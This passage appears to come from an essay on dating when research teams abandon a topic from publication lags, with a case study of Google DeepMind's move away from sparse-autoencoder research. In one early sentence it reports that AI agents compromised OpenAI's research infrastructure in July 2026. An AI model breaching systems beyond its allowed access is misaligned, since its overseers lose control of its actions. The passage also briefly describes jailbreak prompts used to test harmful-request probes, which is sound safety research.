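It is better to divide the lag into stages and shorten only those that AI is likely to affect. Suppose a nine-month lag consists of three months of hands-on work, two months waiting for computing power and four months waiting for a deadline and a decision. If AI makes the hands-on work three times as fast, the lag falls to seven months, a reduction of 22 percent. Organisers still decide how long conference review takes, and a funder's decision time still depends on its committees and legal checks.

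Some stages may even become longer. If AI produces results faster than people can check them, careful groups may wait longer before publishing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others that day and made further corrections later in the month. Safety problems can cause delays too. OpenAI restricted its training systems and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026.

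A drop in the lag can make a topic appear to grow. Suppose researchers start 20 projects every month, and each project produces one paper. Projects started before month 0 take nine months, and those started in month 0 or later take seven. Months 7 and 8 then have 40 papers each, because slow old projects and fast new ones finish together, and the count returns to 20 in month 9. An observer who assumed a constant lag would wrongly infer a burst of new projects. If the lag instead lengthened from seven months to nine, there would be no papers in months 7 and 8, and researchers would seem to have abandoned the topic for a while.

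The number of projects started can also rise while lags shorten. EconoTimes reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, the work going into safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026. The company linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into the area and the aftermath of a July security incident. If OpenAI publishes more safety papers in 2027, both the extra effort and faster work may have contributed.

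Recent projects can make lags look shorter than they are, because only the quick ones have produced papers. In the worked example, the mean lag is nine months. But nine months after a group of projects starts, only those with lags of six or nine months have produced papers, and their mean lag is eight months. An observer could mistake this for a speed-up due to AI, but can avoid the mistake by tracking each month's starts as a separate group, as the Census Bureau does with building permits.

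Until good measurements exist, the observer can fit the break twice, once with the old lags and once with the shortest plausible ones. If the mean lag is between seven and nine months, a fall in papers centred on month 9 points to a fall in starts between months 0 and 2.

### A single team with few papers

These methods need many papers. A team one-twentieth the size of the one in the worked example would start one project a month, and later 0.4. Its expected three-month totals would fall from 3 papers to 2.55, then 1.65 and finally 1.2. The whole fall is about one standard deviation, so a break fitted to such a series would mostly reflect noise.

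For a single team, the observer should date individual projects and use those dates as bounds on the decision date. Epidemiologists use a similar method to estimate when a patient contracted HIV. The virus gradually reduces a type of immune cell, so the patient's first cell count after diagnosis helps to date the infection. Sun and colleagues call this an extended form of back-calculation. A project's code history and the AI models it tested can similarly help to date its start.

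Suppose a team posts its last preprint on an old method on 1 December 2026, and its earlier projects took between 6 and 12 months. If this one did too, it started between 1 December 2025 and 1 June 2026. The first commit in the project's repository, on 10 February 2026, moves the latest start date back to that day. If the project was a substantial new commitment to the method, the team had not yet decided to abandon it by 1 December 2025.

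The latest possible decision date has to come from different evidence, such as a dated statement. If a member wrote on 20 July 2026 that the team had stopped taking on such projects, the team had decided by then, and the December 2026 preprint came from a project already under way. The decision then falls between 1 December 2025 and 20 July 2026, a range of 231 days. If the first commit contains a plan for work that has not yet begun, the project started around 10 February 2026, and the range shrinks to about 160 days.

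## A case with known dates: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful test of these methods because its members have written about when and why they changed direction. In 2024 they worked mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in March 2025 they announced that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority. But they kept publishing about SAEs, so their papers, software releases and statements suggest different dates for the change.

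### The results behind the decision

In a post of 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to an AI model. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns from its training examples.

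The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, using one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some of which included new jailbreaks, or wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Other test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

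The researchers also trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. It scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than a probe trained on the activity itself, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

This was a hard test for SAEs to win because the linear probe scored so close to the maximum that no other method could have beaten it by much. SAEs had also helped the linear probe by showing the team that only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. Smith and colleagues added that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might need many features to capture it.

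The team therefore also based its decision on negative results from other projects on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and on the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Two of the DeepMind researchers co-authored that study, and according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, its lead authors did the work under one of them, Neel Nanda, in MATS, a research training programme. An observer who treated the two studies as evidence that separate groups were losing confidence would count some of the same people twice.

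The first post about the probing results appeared on 1 November 2024, and by 3 March 2025 the researchers were calling their results "substantially more negative". In one test, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets when they used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and on 19.6 percent when they used the whole text. The latter figure fell to 8.7 percent once the researchers let an ordinary probe use the whole text as well.

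### Checking the dates

The table puts the main traces in order.

| Date | Trace | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | Team update | SAEs were the team's main subject |
| 1 November 2024 | First post on the probing study | The study had produced early results |
| 6 February 2025 | Open Philanthropy's funding call | The funder wanted alternatives to SAEs |
| February 2025 | Preprint of the probing study | The study had reached its negative conclusion |
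| 24 February 2025 | DeepMind job post | The team had lowered the priority of SAE research |
| 26 March 2025 | Post on negative results | The team had announced the change and its reasons |
| July 2025 | Probing study at ICML 2025 | Reviewers had accepted the study |
| 16 September 2025 | Cover date of the Gemma Scope 2 paper | Work on new SAE tools was probably well advanced |
| 30 November or 1 December 2025 | Post on pragmatic interpretability | The team had described a broader pivot |
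| 19 December 2025 | Release of Gemma Scope 2 | The tools were public |

Two of these dates are uncertain. The Gemma Scope 2 paper cites a preprint from October 2025, which is later than the date on the paper's cover, so the paper must have been revised after that date. The post on pragmatic interpretability appeared the day before the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), whose transcript is dated 1 December. That would put the post on 30 November, but it could have appeared on 1 December if the time zones differed or the talk was on the second day of an event.

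Open Philanthropy's funding call came 18 days before the job post, but the funder's interest in "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders" was probably not an early sign of DeepMind's decision. The detailed guide to the call, now on Coefficient Giving's website, describes SAEs and related methods as "a significant breakthrough" but also lists several of their problems. The funder wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape", and the guide's examples of fundable projects include probes trained on SAE features.

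A funder can look for alternatives to a popular method without having lost confidence in it. The call is good evidence that people outside DeepMind knew about the problems with SAEs by 6 February, but it doesn't help to date DeepMind's decision.

### Bounding the decision

The latest possible date for the decision is 24 February 2025, 30 days before the announcement in March. On that day, Google DeepMind advertised jobs on a new subteam that would use interpretability methods to make its products safer. According to an answer in the post about how much freedom recruits would have, the team had "recently de-prioritised" SAE research after disappointing results. Authors can edit forum posts, so an archived copy from February 2025 would make this date more certain.

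*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), published on 19 April 2024, lists the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. If those were still its plans on that date, the team made the decision in the 311 days between the update and the job post.

Weaker evidence narrows the range. The team gave the probing study as one of its reasons, and that study's results were more negative in February 2025 than in November 2024. If the later results influenced the team, it made the decision between 1 November 2024 and 24 February 2025, a range of 115 days.

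The decision probably came late in that range. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. On 6 February 2025, he wrote in a call for applications from researchers he might supervise that he was less excited about SAEs than in earlier rounds but would still supervise projects on them. These statements and the word "recently" in the job post suggest a decision in January or February 2025. But Nanda may have changed his mind before or after the team changed its priorities, so the 115-day range is safer.

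The post on pragmatic interpretability describes a larger change, in which the Google DeepMind team moved "over the past year" from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working directly on safety problems. Taken literally, the phrase covers December 2024 to November 2025. The midpoint is about 1 June 2025, more than three months after the job post showed that SAE research had already lost priority.

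The larger change also began before the February job post, which called the new subteam "a pivot from the team's previous standard approach". Nanda traced the change in thinking to 2024. He felt he had learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to improve SAEs' scores on technical measures. The team made more progress once it began to ask what it could do with SAEs.

### What each kind of evidence would suggest

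Someone who saw only the titles of the team's papers would probably have missed the change. The probing study appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and at ICML in July, and the Gemma Scope 2 paper was public by December. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* also lists a 2025 study of crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, co-authored by Nanda. A keyword search would count all of these as SAE papers, including the one that reported poor results for SAEs.

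Suppose the observer had learned that the team was leaving the topic and treated the Gemma Scope 2 paper as carry-over. In the earlier example of a laboratory with nine-month projects and a four-month publication delay, the decision came 4 to 13 months before the last paper. Counting back the same interval from 19 December 2025 puts the decision between 19 November 2024 and 19 August 2025. This overlaps the range from the team's statements, but partly by luck, because the paper may not have been carry-over.

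Forum posts changed sooner. On Nanda's list, 13 of the 15 posts from 18 July to 19 December 2024 mention SAEs in the title. Only two of the five posts from 6 February to 26 March 2025 do, and both report disappointing results. This points to a change between 19 December and 6 February. But with so few posts, randomly shuffling the titles would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 percent of the time. The list also mixes the team's own work with projects by people Nanda supervised, so the timing of the posts partly depends on a training programme's schedule.

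The team released its first large set of SAEs, Gemma Scope, in 2024 and a bigger one at the end of 2025. An observer who relied on these software releases would have wrongly concluded that the team's commitment to SAEs had grown.

| Evidence used alone | What an observer would infer |
|---|---|
| Paper titles | No departure from the topic by the end of 2025 |
| Forum post titles | A change between 19 December 2024 and 6 February 2025 |
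| Software releases | Growing commitment to SAEs |
| Announcement of March 2025 | A decision by 26 March 2025 |
| Job post | A decision by 24 February 2025 |
| Post on pragmatic interpretability | A gradual change between December 2024 and November 2025 |

Statements gave the best dates, but the most useful one was a remark in the February post, which is about hiring, so only someone who read the full text would find it. The title of the March post, by contrast, announces the lower priority for SAE research. An observer could also easily have dated the decision from a talk. The title page of Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, dated 27 March, refers to "waning enthusiasm" for SAEs, but by then the team had announced its decision.

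### Interpreting Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes what the company believed to be the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The tools cover five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They have more than a trillion parameters in total, and making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The release came 268 days after the March post, which the technical paper's six authors had also written. The release alone does not show that the team was unwilling to give up a method in which it had invested so much.

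The first problem with this conclusion is that outsiders don't know when the project began. Google released the first Gemma 3 models in March 2025, but the researchers worked at Google and may have had early access to them. If they began before the team changed its priorities, some of the work was carry-over.

The paper's contents give a little evidence about the timing of the work. The paper uses a fine-tuning method from a preprint that another researcher posted in March 2025, so that part of the work probably came after the decision. The smallest Gemma 3 model came out only in August, about a month before the date on the paper's cover, but the team could have trained tools for the larger models first.

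Even if the entire project began after the decision, it would be compatible with the team's announcement. Smith and colleagues had written that they were not giving up on SAEs, which they still considered useful for investigating unexplained behaviour in models. They had lowered the priority of research on improving the method itself.

The purpose of the release fits that distinction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they made the release in response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks. They say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", and their suggestions for other researchers include testing SAEs against simple alternatives. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also acknowledges that basic SAE research is a lower priority and presents the tools as a resource for the community.

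The team also had good reasons to make the tools apart from the effort it had already spent. Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power, which DeepMind had and most outside researchers lack. The team could adapt its existing code, and one person, Callum McDougall, led most of the work. The money and time spent on the old code were sunk costs, but having the code meant the new project needed less of both, which is a sound reason to do it.

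But the project continued some research on the method as well as routine maintenance. McDougall and colleagues developed a new way to start training SAEs that span several layers of a model. Their stated reasons don't rule out attachment to the method, because people who continue a project for bad reasons may give good ones. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know what resources the team expected the remaining work to take when it approved the project, and how useful it expected the tools to be. Without that evidence, the release doesn't show that the team continued because of sunk costs.

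### Those who still see promise in SAEs

Some researchers thought the negative results came from testing SAEs on the wrong task. An SAE finds features without the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. One reader of the March post argued that researchers had started with a human concept and searched for it inside the model, whereas SAEs were attractive because they might reveal the concepts the model itself uses.

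Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related argument in the comments. He thought SAEs could be most valuable where researchers can't collect data that isolates an unwanted pattern. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that a simple word-deletion method also did well on this task, which meant the task was easier than he had expected and the result was weaker support for his approach. He still thought the argument applied to harder cases.

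The DeepMind team accepted part of this argument. In his December talk, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often each situation arises and how much it matters for safety.

Work on SAEs also continued elsewhere. Shallow Review estimated that 50 to 100 full-time staff were working in 2025 on sparse coding, the wider family of methods that includes SAEs. That estimate doesn't show whether people were joining or leaving, but it makes it unlikely that everyone in the field left when DeepMind did.

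Korznikov and colleagues published critical tests of SAEs in 2026. At ICLR that year, other researchers presented work on whether the features people find easiest to interpret are also the most useful for steering a model. Both critics and users of SAEs were still producing papers on them, so an observer of the field should count the two groups' papers separately.

### Why papers could not date MIRI's decision

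DeepMind's papers were misleading because they kept appearing after the decision. MIRI's papers were a poor signal for the opposite reason, since it had published so little of its 2017 research before giving it up. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Soares's December 2020 statement that the work had largely failed is therefore much better evidence than any count of papers.

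A rough calculation shows how long an observer of papers might have had to wait. Suppose an institute completes ten projects a year but publishes only one of them. If it stops all ten at once, the formula for silence given earlier becomes:

chance of silence if the work is continuing = e^(−months without a paper ÷ 12)

This chance falls to 5 percent only after 36 months. If the institute stopped in June 2020, the silence would not be strong evidence until June 2023, two and a half years after MIRI's actual announcement. If it had published all ten projects each year, less than four months of silence would have been enough.

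Both estimates assume that the observer can tell which papers belong to the abandoned programme. That was difficult with MIRI, because it described its private research only in general terms.
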